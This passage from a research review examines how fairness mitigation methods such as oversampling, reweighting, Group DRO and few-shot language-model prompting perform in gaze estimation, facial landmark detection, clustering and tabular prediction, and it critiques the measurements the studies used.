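Here $E_g(\tau)$ is the share of group $g$'s pictures with an error of at most $\tau$ degrees. If one group's errors were always two degrees larger than the other's, $W$ would be 2.

The main training set has 118,650 pictures of white people and 12,950 of Black people. All five models tested were 0.8 to 1.5 degrees less accurate for Black people. The researchers then tried copying the smaller groups' pictures, sampling them more often and giving them more weight in the loss. For the PureGaze model, more frequent sampling cut the gap between Black and white people from 1.5 degrees to 0.7, mostly by improving results for Black people. For the CrossGaze model, copying pictures widened the gap from 0.8 degrees to 1.5 and made the estimates worse for both groups.

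Each treatment improved fairness in only 68 to 77 of a possible 160 comparisons, some of which were ties. Even those counts overstate the improvement. When Akgül and colleagues reweighted the loss of a model called MCGaze, its average error rose from about 10 degrees to over 18 for white people and from 11 to over 18 for Asian people. The errors became so large and variable that a statistical test no longer found a difference between the two groups, and this counted as two improvements.

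In theory, the three treatments are nearly equivalent, so the large differences between them must come from details of training. One possible cause is that the weights average 3 rather than 1, which triples the typical size of the loss. The researchers also suggest that if poor lighting or low contrast hides the eyes in a group's pictures, giving those pictures extra weight makes the model fit noise.

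Group DRO fared even worse when Iurada and colleagues applied it to locating 68 points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A prediction counted as a success if the average distance between predicted and true points was less than 8% of the distance between the eyes. Under standard training, success rates differed between groups by more than five percentage points. Group DRO succeeded on none of the test pictures, even after an extensive search for better settings. The worst group's loss fell so slowly that the algorithm kept all the weight on that group. But a network trained only on one group's faces should still learn to locate facial points, so the problem is probably the optimisation rather than the goal. Three methods that align the groups' features generally did better than standard training, though one of them widened the gap between young and old people while raising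 success rates for both.

There is less evidence on other tasks. Parziale and colleagues found that rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1 was the most effective practice for clustering, which sorts people into groups by similarity. From their description, however, some of their fairness measures are distances between the centres of clusters. Rescaling inputs to a smaller range shortens these distances even if nobody is treated more fairly. *FairMedFM* (2024) provides a way to test pretrained medical models on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions, with eight datasets and three mitigation methods.

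### Language models in place of conventional classifiers

Some developers now use language models to make predictions from tables, turning each row into a sentence and adding a few labelled examples. Li and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing fair examples for GPT-4o-mini with eight conventional mitigation methods, on six tasks concerning income, reoffending and credit. The conventional methods were on average 11% more accurate in relative terms, and their parity gaps were 48% smaller. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not reverse the result on the income data.

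The comparison is uneven because each prompt contained only 16 examples, while the conventional classifiers learned from the whole training set. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on all the data, the results improved a great deal. The fine-tuned models predicted significantly better than the conventional methods in 37.5% of comparisons, but they were still not significantly fairer in any. A language model therefore offers no clear advantage in fairness for an ordinary table of numbers and categories.

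Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, probably because they used artificial test sets with equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from a balanced test set of this kind to a random sample of the income data, the average parity gap more than doubled and the gap in true positive rates grew by half.

Part of this is expected, because the balanced set gives every group the same base rate, which tends to shrink the parity gap. The change in true positive rates may be sampling noise. Each test set had 512 people. The balanced set had 128 women with high incomes, while a random sample would have about 19. If the true positive rate were 70% for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points in the random sample and 5 in the balanced set. The balanced set therefore hides a real difference in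 approval rates, and the random sample is too small to measure error rates well.
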